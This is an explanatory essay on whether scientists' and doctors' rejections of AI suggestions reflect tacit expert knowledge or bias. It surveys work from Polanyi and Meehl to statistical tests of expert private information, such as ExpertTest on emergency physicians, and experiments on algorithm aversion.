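# When Scientists Reject AI Suggestions: Tacit Expert Knowledge, Bias and Oversight

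## What can an expert know that an AI system does not?

AI systems now make suggestions to working scientists and doctors, such as a molecule to synthesise, a material to try, a diagnosis to consider or a hypothesis to test. A human expert usually still decides whether to act, and experts reject many of the suggestions, which clinicians call an override. Two bodies of research bear on whether such rejections deserve respect. One began with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and concerns tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words or data. The other goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did better. Taken alone, the first makes almost every rejection look justified and the second almost none.

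Drug discovery chemists spend a lot of time reviewing lists of "hits", compounds that showed some activity in a first laboratory test, and deciding which to drop. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe describes one such judgement in Chemistry World's *Trusting our intuition too strongly highlights how little we know*. Metformin, a diabetes drug, is one of the most successful medicines of all time. Had it turned up as a hit early in Lowe's career, Lowe would have thrown it out at once, for little reason except that it looks wrong to a chemist. It is very small, has more nitrogen atoms than carbon atoms, and could be mistaken for a chemical that keeps barnacles off boats.

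Lowe's rejection of metformin is imagined, and no AI system proposed the drug. But the same kind of chemist judges structures from generative models just as quickly, and that quick judgment has some value because it comes from years of projects that worked and projects that didn't. Lowe still refuses to work on some classes of compound, such as polyphenols. With experience, though, Lowe has come to want a clear reason before rejecting an odd structure, and would rather run a few experiments first.

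### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains how this can happen. A cyclist keeps upright without being able to say how, and may hold an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi's explanation is that people attend to some things (focal awareness) by relying on their awareness of others (subsidiary awareness). A batter attends to the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead. People can describe what they attend to, but they describe what they rely on badly or not at all, and turning their attention to it tends to ruin the performance. Polanyi thought doctors diagnose in the same way, recognising the overall look of a disease much as anyone recognises a face. He thought a textbook list of symptoms was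 no use to a student who hadn't practised at the bedside.

Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked to identify the syllables, they named the wrong ones. So people can act on real knowledge and still explain it incorrectly. In the same way, a chemist's decision to drop a compound could be sound even if the stated reason is wrong.

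Polanyi argued mostly from examples, but the sociologist Harry Collins did fieldwork. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Published papers were available, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. Laboratories learned through visits, phone calls, or taking on someone from a place that already had a working laser, and even then first attempts often failed.

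Part of the trouble was that the source laboratories didn't know what mattered in their own machines. One supplied equations for the curve of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One group found the electrodes impossibly hard to make, but another filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Scientists were also sometimes secretive, answering a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. The same history also gives reason to be wary of expert rejection. The Canadians built the first device despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not possibly work, and a journal turned down their first article because a referee found it not particularly interesting.

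Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, later sorted what passes between laboratories into five kinds:

- Concealed knowledge: tricks that the holder keeps back, or that a journal has no room for.
- Mismatched salience: the two parties focus on different variables, so one doesn't think to tell and the other doesn't think to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge: words and photographs fail to convey it, but pointing or demonstrating works.
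- Unrecognised knowledge: the holder does something right without realising that it matters.
- Uncognised knowledge: an ability like speaking one's native language grammatically, which people pick up only by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

Most of this is knowledge that nobody has put into words yet. Only uncognised knowledge might be impossible to spell out, and Collins leaves open whether it is. The distinction matters in practice because a laboratory can give unsaid knowledge to a machine once somebody finds the words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) retells the best-known case, in which nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. In structured interviews about specific incidents, researchers drew out a set of cues,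 some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Other nurses now learn those cues from a training programme.

Similarly, according to *MatClaw* (2026), an AI agent for materials simulation wrote correct code but lacked practical knowledge, such as how long a simulation has to run before its results mean anything. One-sentence instructions supplied much of what was missing. Sometimes experts can state their objection completely. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, reported making 41 new inorganic compounds. According to *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026), the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the work and concluded that none of the compounds was new, and the journal eventually published a formal correction. Anyone with the training can check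 an objection like that, which isn't possible when an expert says only that a result looks wrong.

Tacit knowledge is not necessarily out of a machine's reach. A neural network can learn to recognise tumours from labelled images without a list of features, as a human expert can. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises an argument by Budding that large language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a well-defined philosophical sense. Collins and Thorne (2026) take the opposite view in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, using the example of gravitational-wave physicists explaining how they chose to ignore a fringe paper. They argue that such judgements form in conversations within small, closed expert groups, which language models cannot currently access. This looks like the stronger argument here because it concerns access, but it would lose much of its force if the physicists'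 conversations were in the training data.

### Four sources of a rejection

The question to ask about a rejected suggestion is whether the expert had private information, meaning information that the system's inputs lacked. Private information need not be tacit. A colleague's phone call about a contaminated batch, for example, can be summarized in one sentence. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives typical laboratory examples, such as which reagents behave differently from one supplier to the next and which published protocols work only after an adjustment that nobody wrote down. Much private information concerns failures, because journals mostly publish successes. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) points to abandoned notebooks, rejected grants and the "tacit kill lists" that circulate in laboratories. Scientists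 interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) also described judging problems on the spot by sight, touch and even smell.

Bias is a systematic tendency to reject or accept suggestions for reasons unrelated to their quality. Chemistry World describes an exercise in which chemists across a drug discovery organisation rated lists of compounds for a screening collection. They agreed little with one another, and personal history seemed to drive their ratings. A chemist who had once had a bad experience with a certain structure rejected anything like it, while a colleague remembered the same structure fondly. One bad project is some evidence about a class of compounds, but it is seldom enough to justify rejecting the whole class permanently. Distrust of machines as such would be another bias, and a separate body of experiments examines whether people have it.

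The same chemists also disagreed with themselves. When they saw the same lists again some months later, without knowing it, their ratings had shifted. That is noise, variation in judgement that has nothing to do with the outcome, and it does more damage than people expect. Kahneman and Klein describe a striking demonstration by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. Twenty-nine clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician Goldberg fitted a regression, a weighted sum of the 11 test scales that best reproduced that clinician's own judgements. On new cases the regression was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It had no knowledge that the clinician lacked. It just applied the clinician's own policy the same way every time. (The yardstick here was an independent diagnosis, so this is agreement with other assessors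 rather than with some later event.)

Finally, an expert may have a different objective from the system. According to *The Chemical Imitation Game*, an experienced medicinal chemist asks whether a molecule is likely to work, whether anyone can make it affordably, and whether it is novel enough to support a patent. A doctor may be considering liability, or may know that the patient has already refused the treatment. Rejecting a suggestion for such reasons can be right even when the system's prediction is accurate. These rejections also make it harder to measure how good experts' decisions are. If a company drops a potent molecule because a rival owns the patent, and somebody later counts it as a missed drug, the chemist will wrongly appear to have made a mistake. Often the solution is to tell the system about the cost or the patent. Some newer generative models are already coupled to programs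 that plan a synthesis and predict other properties.

Real rejections mix these. Lowe's imagined verdict on metformin has experience in it, and prejudice, and very likely some noise.

### When a rejection carries information

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what to look for. Suppose 30% of an AI system's suggestions are good. An expert reviews them and rejects 80% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. Out of 100 suggestions the expert rejects 12 good ones (40% of 30) and 56 bad ones (80% of 70), so the chance that a rejected suggestion is good is

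0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.68 ≈ 18%.

The rejection has lowered the estimate from 30% to 18%. If a second expert rejects 60% of all suggestions, good or bad, the calculation becomes 0.18 / 0.60, and the estimate stays at 30%. This expert may be just as busy, senior and confident as the first, but their rejections carry no information, because only the difference between the rejection rates for good and bad suggestions matters.

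Bias and noise both shrink that gap. The table adds two more invented experts. One is as skilled as the first but dismisses half of all suggestions unread because they came from a machine. The other applies the same skill half the time and otherwise rejects 60% of suggestions at random.

| Expert | Rejects bad | Rejects good | Chance a rejected suggestion is good | Chance an accepted suggestion is good |
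|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80% | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Indiscriminate | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Skilled, dismisses half unread | 90% | 70% | 25% | 56% |
| Skilled half the time | 70% | 50% | 23% | 42% |

The expert who dismisses half the suggestions unread still accepts suggestions that are as good as ever, so anyone who checks only those will find nothing wrong. But this expert rejects 21 of the 30 good suggestions, while the skilled expert without the prejudice rejects 12.

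Even after the skilled expert rejects a molecule, an 18% chance that it is good may well justify a cheap assay, though not an expensive trial. The 30% starting figure has to be the chance given everything the system already takes into account. If the expert mostly rejects suggestions that the system scored low, the rejections will look shrewd but add nothing, and detecting this takes statistical tests on suggestions with equal scores. The calculation also requires knowing how many rejected suggestions were good, but these outcomes are usually missing because nobody tries the rejected suggestions.

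### Broken legs

Kahneman and Klein write that Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies comparing the predictions of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The predictions covered things like academic success and whether a patient would reoffend, so they could be checked against outcomes. The models used only part of the information that the clinicians had, and were more accurate in almost every case. The pattern held in later studies. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's statement in the book's 1996 preface that no more than 5% of 136 studies across many fields favoured the clinician.

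Meehl did give an example of where a formula must fail. A formula predicts from someone's habits that they will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but they have just broken a leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in its data, yet anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. This is an especially clear case of private information, because the fact is easy to verify and it plainly rules out the trip.

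Meehl later concluded that when clinicians can see a formula's prediction and are free to overrule it, they find too many broken-leg exceptions, and their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. Each case has some peculiar detail that feels decisive. "More nitrogens than carbons" felt like such an exception to the young Lowe, but a chemist who knows that a compound of the same family decomposed in the freezer last spring has something much closer to a real one.

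It is less clear how far these results apply to laboratories. Most of the early studies tested forecasts about people, which a formula could learn to make from many past cases. A model proposing a molecule unlike anything in its training data is in a weaker position than Meehl's formulas were, although the same is true of the chemist.

### Where intuition earns trust

Daniel Kahneman, known for showing where intuition fails, and Gary Klein, known for showing where it works, especially among fire commanders, set out to map their disagreement and found they mostly agreed. They give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. The neonatal nurse meets both conditions, because infection gives early signs and the blood test soon shows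 whether the hunch was right. A stock trader fails the first, because today's price would already reflect any public cue to tomorrow's price.

The expert's confidence is not one of the conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Feedback from the officer school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but his feeling of insight persisted.

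The two conditions also suggest how an outsider might test someone whose knowledge stays tacit. In the sapphire study, Collins describes Glasgow physicists trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a struck crystal goes on ringing. They kept failing, yet they came to believe the Russian result without having seen it, largely because of a week they spent with a Russian colleague. He couldn't write his skill down, but he made small predictions that came true in front of them, such as that a certain change to the apparatus would make things worse. The measurement finally worked on a later visit, in the summer of 1999.

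Drug development gives chemists very little timely feedback on their judgements. *AI Was Supposed To Discover New Drugs. Where Are They?* (Science Friday, 2025) notes that finding a drug can take decades, and as of October 2025 none of the few AI-designed drugs to reach clinical trials had won approval. A chemist may wait most of a career to learn whether a handful of early judgements were right. If the chemist rejects a compound, it is never tested, so no result can show that the rejection was wrong. Kahneman and Klein retell a more harmful example of a judgement protected from correction, in which an early twentieth-century physician seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to come down with typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so he could have caused the infections he predicted.

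AI systems also get too little feedback. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* attributes some failures of AI-designed drugs in mid-stage trials to training data with too few failed experiments. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when a professional is skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, which they think is the norm. A chemist can find out fairly quickly whether a reaction works, and does so hundreds of times. "Nobody will be able to make this" therefore deserves a good deal more deference than "this will never be a drug", even when the same chemist sounds equally sure of both.

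## How can private information be told apart from bias?

Suppose an emergency physician sends home a patient whom a risk score would have admitted. The physician may have learned something from talking to the patient that the score doesn't include, or may simply dislike the score. The hospital record looks the same either way, and asking the physician helps little, because people can act on real knowledge and still explain it wrongly. A single case can't distinguish the two explanations, but several hundred might if the records show what information the score used, what the physician decided and what happened to each patient.

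An expert can have private information and be biased at the same time, so each needs its own test. The first is whether the expert's decisions contain useful information that the algorithm's inputs lack, and the second is whether the expert makes mistakes that no private information could excuse.

### Why comparing accuracy is not enough

Most people would start by checking who is right more often. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a small model to show why that fails. The outcome is a sum of three parts:

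Y = X + U + noise

X stands for what is in the data, such as laboratory values, and U for something that only the expert can observe. The algorithm has only X and makes the best possible use of it, which is to predict that Y will equal X. The expert has both X and U but uses them crudely, registering only whether each is positive or negative (+1 or −1), and is a bit erratic as well:

expert's forecast = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

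Alur and colleagues drew X uniformly between −2 and 2, U uniformly between −1 and 1, and both noise terms from a standard normal distribution. The algorithm's mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 1.33. The expert's was 2.67, and the best possible rescaling of the expert's forecasts lowered it only to 1.92.

The expert's forecast contains sign(U), which no algorithm can infer from X. A hospital going by those figures would drop the expert and lose this information. Subtracting sign(X) from the expert's forecast and adding a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction reduces the error from 1.33 to about 1.21. The combination is more accurate than either alone, which is what complementarity means.

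Another expert has no access to U and forecasts sign(X) plus noise. Everything this expert knows is already in X, but their expected error is also 2.67, so they cannot be told apart by accuracy from the expert who does have access to U.

The noise term in an expert's decisions can include strange influences. Alur and colleagues cite a study by Eren and Mocan, who found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Like private information, the judge's mood is unavailable to an algorithm, but it has no bearing on the juvenile's case.

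### Swapping the decisions

The test that Alur and colleagues propose, ExpertTest, starts from a null hypothesis, the dull possibility that a statistical test tries to rule out. Here it is that once the algorithm's inputs are known, the expert's judgement adds no further information about the outcome. In symbols, with Ŷ for the expert's judgement,

Y ⫫ Ŷ | X

which reads "Y is independent of Ŷ given X". The procedure goes like this:

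1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the expert's actual decisions. (Any other measure of loss, such as squared error, will do.)
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision the expert made about the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin-tossing many times, and work out how often the swapped decisions have fewer errors than the real ones, counting a tie as half.

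If the null hypothesis is true, luck determined which of two identical-looking patients the expert admitted and which the expert sent home. Swapping the two decisions should then do no harm on average, and the real decisions should look like any of the swapped sets. If the real decisions beat nearly all the swapped ones, luck is a poor explanation. The share from the last step is approximately the p-value, the probability of doing this well without private information.

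The method doesn't require a theory of how the expert thinks or a particular algorithm for comparison. Any algorithm must give the same prediction for two patients with identical inputs, so an expert who can reliably tell such patients apart has information that no algorithm could get from those inputs alone. In simulations of the model above with 1,000 cases, the test detected the crude expert's hidden information 94% of the time. When the researchers formed the pairs using both U and X, so that nothing was hidden, the test gave a false alarm 3% of the time.

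### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one academic health system between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the gut. The emergency physician had to admit or discharge each of them. A standard risk score for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, runs from 0 to 23 and adds up points for nine inputs, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. The researchers counted an adverse outcome if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one.

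The table compares the physicians with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome whom the rule admits, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it sends home.

| Decision rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
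| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians were right 55% of the time and the score, with a cut-off of 7, was right 79% of the time. But accuracy counts an unnecessary night in hospital and a missed haemorrhage as equally bad, and no physician does. With that cut-off, 27% of the patients who went on to have an adverse outcome, around 400 people, would have been sent home. Physicians sent home about 1% of them. For the score to be as cautious as the physicians, the cut-off has to be 0, and the physicians then do slightly better, with a specificity of 24% against 19%. Raising the cut-off to 1 lowers sensitivity by about one percentage point and increases specificity to 33%, so the score is still a strong competitor.

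ExpertTest gave a much clearer result. It used 1,000 pairs of patients, each pair identical on all nine inputs. In most pairs, both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome, so swapping their decisions would not have changed the physicians' record. In the other 44 pairs, physicians had admitted the right patient in 42 and the wrong one in 2 (p < 0.001).

The smallest version of the test can be checked by hand. With the 100 closest pairs, five swaps raise the number of errors and one lowers it. A coin toss for each of these six pairs gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely results. The swapped record beats the real one only if the one bad pair gets swapped and none of the five good ones do, which is 1 result in 64. The two records tie if no pair gets swapped (1 result) or if the bad pair and exactly one good pair do (5 results). Ties count half, so

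p = 1/64 + ½ × 6/64 = 4/64 = 0.0625

Alur and colleagues report p = 0.061, using 1,000 rounds of random swapping instead of the exact count. The evidence from 100 pairs alone would be suggestive at best, but with 250 pairs the count is 12 swaps against 1, and p = 0.003.

This result holds however one weighs the two kinds of mistake, because a swap that matters either adds one missed patient and one needless admission or removes one of each. The pattern also held when the researchers paired patients on exact laboratory values instead of the score's coarse bands (36 swaps against 6 in 1,000 pairs), so the physicians weren't just benefiting from the score's rounding.

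### What a pass leaves open

The result concerns admission decisions taken together, so the test can't show whether a physician was wise to discharge a particular patient against the score. Passing the test doesn't rule out bias either. An expert who dismisses half of an AI system's suggestions unread and judges the rest well would still pass, given enough cases, because the decisions would still be related to the outcome to some degree.

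The physicians' information is also "private" only in the sense that the score's nine inputs don't capture it. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but which the score doesn't include. A physician who asks about them has an advantage over the score, but a hospital could easily add medication as an input. A model with the whole record, including the notes, might recover some or all of what the physicians knew. The test would have to be run again with the richer inputs, because passing it with the original nine doesn't guarantee passing it with more.

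The test is harder to run when the inputs are more detailed. Patients described by nine coarse numbers include many identical pairs, but two molecules or two chest X-rays are almost never identical, and pairing merely similar ones is risky. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three continuous inputs and an expert designed to have no private information. When they forced all 500 into pairs, many of them poor matches, the test falsely detected private information every time, because the expert was responding to differences in the visible inputs that the pairing ignored.

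One way around this is to pair cases by the algorithm's score instead of its inputs. In the bleeding study, this gave much the same result, 36 swaps against 3 in 1,000 pairs. But it only tests whether the expert adds anything to this particular score. A better algorithm with the same inputs might make the expert's contribution redundant.

Small samples cause the opposite problem, because the test can miss real expertise. In another simulation, with 1,200 cases, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting an expert who picked the right member of a pair 60% of the time. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the same chance of detection. A very good chemist on a project with a few dozen tested compounds could therefore fail the test, and that failure would not show that the chemist was prejudiced.

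### Finding the cases where the expert helps

Knowing that physicians add something on average is of limited use to a hospital that has to decide whose judgement to follow for the next patient. A follow-up method addresses this by sorting cases into groups within which the algorithms are stuck. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, begin by fixing a class of models, say every model that a hospital could realistically build. A group S of cases is indistinguishable to that class if, for every model f in it,

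|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, so the condition means that inside the group no model's predictions have much to do with what actually happens. The models may well know that the group as a whole is high-risk. They just can't sort its members any further.

Within each group, the method then uses a simple regression to predict the outcome from the expert's judgement alone. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that its squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor correctly classifies 70% of both the ill and the healthy patients. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. A model that can only give everyone a 50% risk has a squared error of 0.25, and using the doctor's judgement lowers this by 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, to 0.21.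 If the doctor's judgement is unrelated to the outcome in that group, the regression gives it no weight, so including it doesn't make the predictions worse.

They applied this to eight algorithms that look for a collapsed lung (atelectasis) on chest X-rays. On a set of 500 X-rays, the algorithms and three radiologists did about equally well. But for 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms answered "collapsed", so they could not help tell those patients apart. One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients in that group who had no collapse, but missed 16% of those who had one.

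The radiologists had only the same X-ray as the algorithms, so what looks like private information must have been a way of reading the image that these eight models hadn't learned. The models date from 2021 or earlier, and a newer one might well have learned it. The benchmark is also weak, because the "truth" was the majority vote of five other radiologists. If radiologists share habits of reading, those habits would look like insight here. The method also doesn't distinguish an expert who has extra data from one who has a better rule. That is fine for improving predictions today, but the difference matters a lot for guessing how long the expert will stay useful.

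Another of their examples is closer to a case of missing data. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried to escape from a puzzle room, and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best set of guessers was right 67.3% of the time, and an algorithm given only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time. The human guesses, made from the whole photograph, still carried information about success within every group of photographs that the algorithm could not tell apart.

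Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied the method to the bleeding patients. The training set of 2,893 patients contained 669 different combinations of the nine inputs. Most combinations had only a handful of patients, far too few to find out where physicians do best. So they settled for groups that no shallow decision tree (one with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row) could split further, which left seven groups.

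Adding the physicians' judgement lowered the squared error only modestly on the 724 held-out patients, from 0.144 to 0.136, which could easily be chance. Using their judgement selectively looked more promising. One rule followed the physicians in one group of patients and automated decisions for the other six groups, which covered 86% of the patients. It would have needlessly admitted 53.6% of the patients without an adverse outcome, compared with 77.0% for the physicians. But it caught only 97.4% of the patients who did have one, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines, so no hospital should adopt it as it stands. The researchers also compared 2,187 rules on the same 724 patients, which probably makes any rule singled out afterwards look better than it is.

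### When nobody tries the rejected suggestion

These studies had the unusual advantage that every case has an outcome, whatever the expert decided. A patient who is sent home, for example, still either bleeds or doesn't. But when a chemist rejects a molecule, there is no outcome to use in the test. Economists call this lack of outcomes the selective labels problem, and the only complete solution is to try a random sample of the rejected suggestions.

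Seeing outcomes only in cases where someone acted misleads the experts as much as the people assessing them. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine through a long run of cases, such as patients who may need a biopsy. The machine is either better or worse than the person, who is trying to work out which. Only a biopsy reveals the correct diagnosis, so the person revises their opinion of the machine only after deciding to do one.

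Suppose a doctor is using one of two machines but doesn't know which. The better one flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy patients, the worse one flags 80% and 20%, and the doctor's own judgement lies in between. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer. A doctor who trusts the machine takes a biopsy from everyone it flags. If it is the better machine, the biopsies will show that 90 flags were right and 90 were wrong. Each correct flag multiplies the odds that this is the better machine by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, but each false one halves them (0.1/0.2). After 90 of each, the doctor will be convinced that the better machine is the worse one. The 810 healthy patients it didn't flag were evidence in its favour, but they had no biopsies, and the doctor drew no conclusion from that.

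As trust declines, the doctor eventually stops following the machine and returns to their own judgement. They then biopsy some patients whom the machine called healthy, and most of those biopsies confirm the machine's result. The doctor's trust recovers and they follow the machine again, but its false alarms start to reduce that trust once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the condition is rare enough, which with the figures above means that fewer than about 40% of patients have it.

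If the condition is common the danger is the reverse. A worse machine then produces many correct flags and relatively few false ones, and the doctor may settle for good on the belief that it is better. (With the same figures, this can happen once more than about 60% of patients have the condition.)

A doctor in this position can repeatedly overrule a better machine without being biased against machines. De Véricourt makes this point in *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), an announcement from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both authors work. The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that real doctors follow this cycle. It also depends on the doctor ignoring the patients who had no biopsy. In the example, the better machine flags 180 patients in 1,000 and the worse one flags 260, so a doctor who knew roughly how common the cancer was could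 learn a good deal about the machine by counting flags.

Chemists who review suggestions from a generative model are probably on the rare side of this result, since most proposed molecules fail.

### When the decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the expert's decision doesn't affect the outcome, which Alur and colleagues call an important limitation. If a doctor diagnoses an infection and prescribes antibiotics, and the patient recovers, the records seem to show that the patient was never in danger. Algorithms trained on such records have the same problem. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) found that existing corrections for imperfectly measured outcomes become much less reliable when decisions affect those outcomes, and they developed a method that addresses both problems together.

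The bleeding study has a milder form of this problem. One of its adverse outcomes is an urgent hospital procedure, which a patient who has gone home cannot have straight away. A discharged patient with the same bleed is recorded as having an adverse outcome only if, within 30 days, they die or return with bleeding to a hospital in the same system. So even if physicians had tossed a coin to decide which of two identical patients to admit, the admitted one would have been somewhat more likely to have a recorded adverse outcome, and the difference would have been mistaken for physicians' insight. Alur and colleagues reply that a different doctor, a gastrointestinal specialist, decides on the procedure, and that readmissions catch many of the missed cases. That makes it unlikely that the whole margin of 42 to 2 is an artefact, but some of it could be.

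### Mistakes that no private information can excuse

The expert may also want something different from what the researcher is measuring. Suppose a doctor doesn't order a stress test for a patient whom a model rates at high risk of a heart attack. The doctor may have seen a reason to think the risk is low, considered the test too hard on someone so frail, or misjudged the risk. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when records of past decisions can distinguish misjudgment from the other two explanations.

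Private information can't be told apart from bias without further assumptions. If the doctor's aims may differ for every type of patient, some set of aims will justify any pattern of decisions. And if untested patients might have had any outcome, the doctor might have predicted their outcomes perfectly. Rambachan proves that either possibility alone can be enough to justify every decision. A researcher who wants to show that an expert is making mistakes therefore has to name some characteristics that should affect only the expert's predictions, not the expert's aims, and assume limits on what the missing outcomes could have been.

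Rambachan did this for New York City judges who decided between 2008 and 2013 whether to release defendants before trial. The outcome is whether a released defendant fails to turn up in court, and it is missing for defendants kept in jail. Because the court system assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge's releases provide evidence about the people a strict judge detains.

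Suppose two judges each get 100 defendants of the same type. The lenient judge releases 90 of them and 18 fail to appear. The other 10 might all have appeared or all have failed to, so among 100 such defendants there are between 18 and 28 who would fail. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 7 fail to appear. That leaves between 11 and 21 failures among the strict judge's 30 detainees, a rate of 37% to 70%. (These numbers are invented, and a real analysis also has to allow for chance.)

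The test then looks for misrankings. A judge who predicts well and applies one standard releases defendants whose risk is below some threshold and detains those above it. Private information can change which side of the threshold an individual falls on, but the people released must still be less risky on average than the people detained. This must also hold when released defendants of one type are compared with detained defendants of another. If the strict judge also releases defendants with a longer record, and 75% of them fail to appear, they fail more often than the detainees of the other type possibly could. Neither private information nor any degree of strictness can explain this, unless the judge has a separate reason to favour defendants with long records.

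Rambachan allowed for such reasons where they seemed plausible, for instance by letting a judge's standard differ with the defendant's race, and still found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. That figure is a lower bound, because a judge who passes the test may still be making mistakes that can't be proved from the data. The judges who failed reacted too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants.

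Nobody seems to have a comparable result for chemists, but the same logic would apply. A company would have to say which features of a molecule can legitimately affect a chemist's aims, such as its cost or patent position, and which should matter only to its chance of working. If the company also rotated projects among chemists at random, it could use the more adventurous chemists' results to estimate limits on how much the cautious ones had missed.

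In the 2022 draft of the paper, Rambachan also estimated the effect of replacing the judges who failed the test with an algorithm. The outcome measure combined missed court dates with the number of people in jail, and assumed the worst about missing outcomes. Replacing the judges only at the extremes of risk, where they made their mistakes, never worsened the outcome and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them in every case could worsen it by up to 25%, depending on the weight given to each harm.

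## Do people reject algorithmic advice more than they should?

Hospital and court records rarely show everything an expert knew when making a decision. Psychologists can avoid this problem by running experiments in which a person and an algorithm receive the same information. If the person then ignores a more accurate algorithm, private information can't be the reason. Such experiments are good for detecting bias, but they tell us much less about scientists, who often have information the algorithm lacks.

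### Losing faith after an error

The best-known experiments of this kind are the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In one of them, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They saw facts about real former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast the percentile of each one's performance among their classmates. A statistical model also forecast these percentiles from the same facts.

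Most participants began with 15 practice cases, which showed them how well the model forecast, how well they forecast themselves, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on 10 new cases. The bonus was $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model missed by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants missed by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, and many of them still bet on themselves. The pattern also appeared when participants forecast how US states rank by number of departing air passengers, where the model made only about half as much error as they did.

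Errors seemed to lower participants' confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the admissions study, participants who had seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 among those who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower participants' confidence in themselves.

Unrealistic expectations may be part of the explanation. In the largest airline study, people who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. But even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

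Before they saw the model make mistakes, participants in this work either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. The work therefore doesn't show that people distrust algorithms in general, although Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers often cite it as proof that they do.

### A small amount of control

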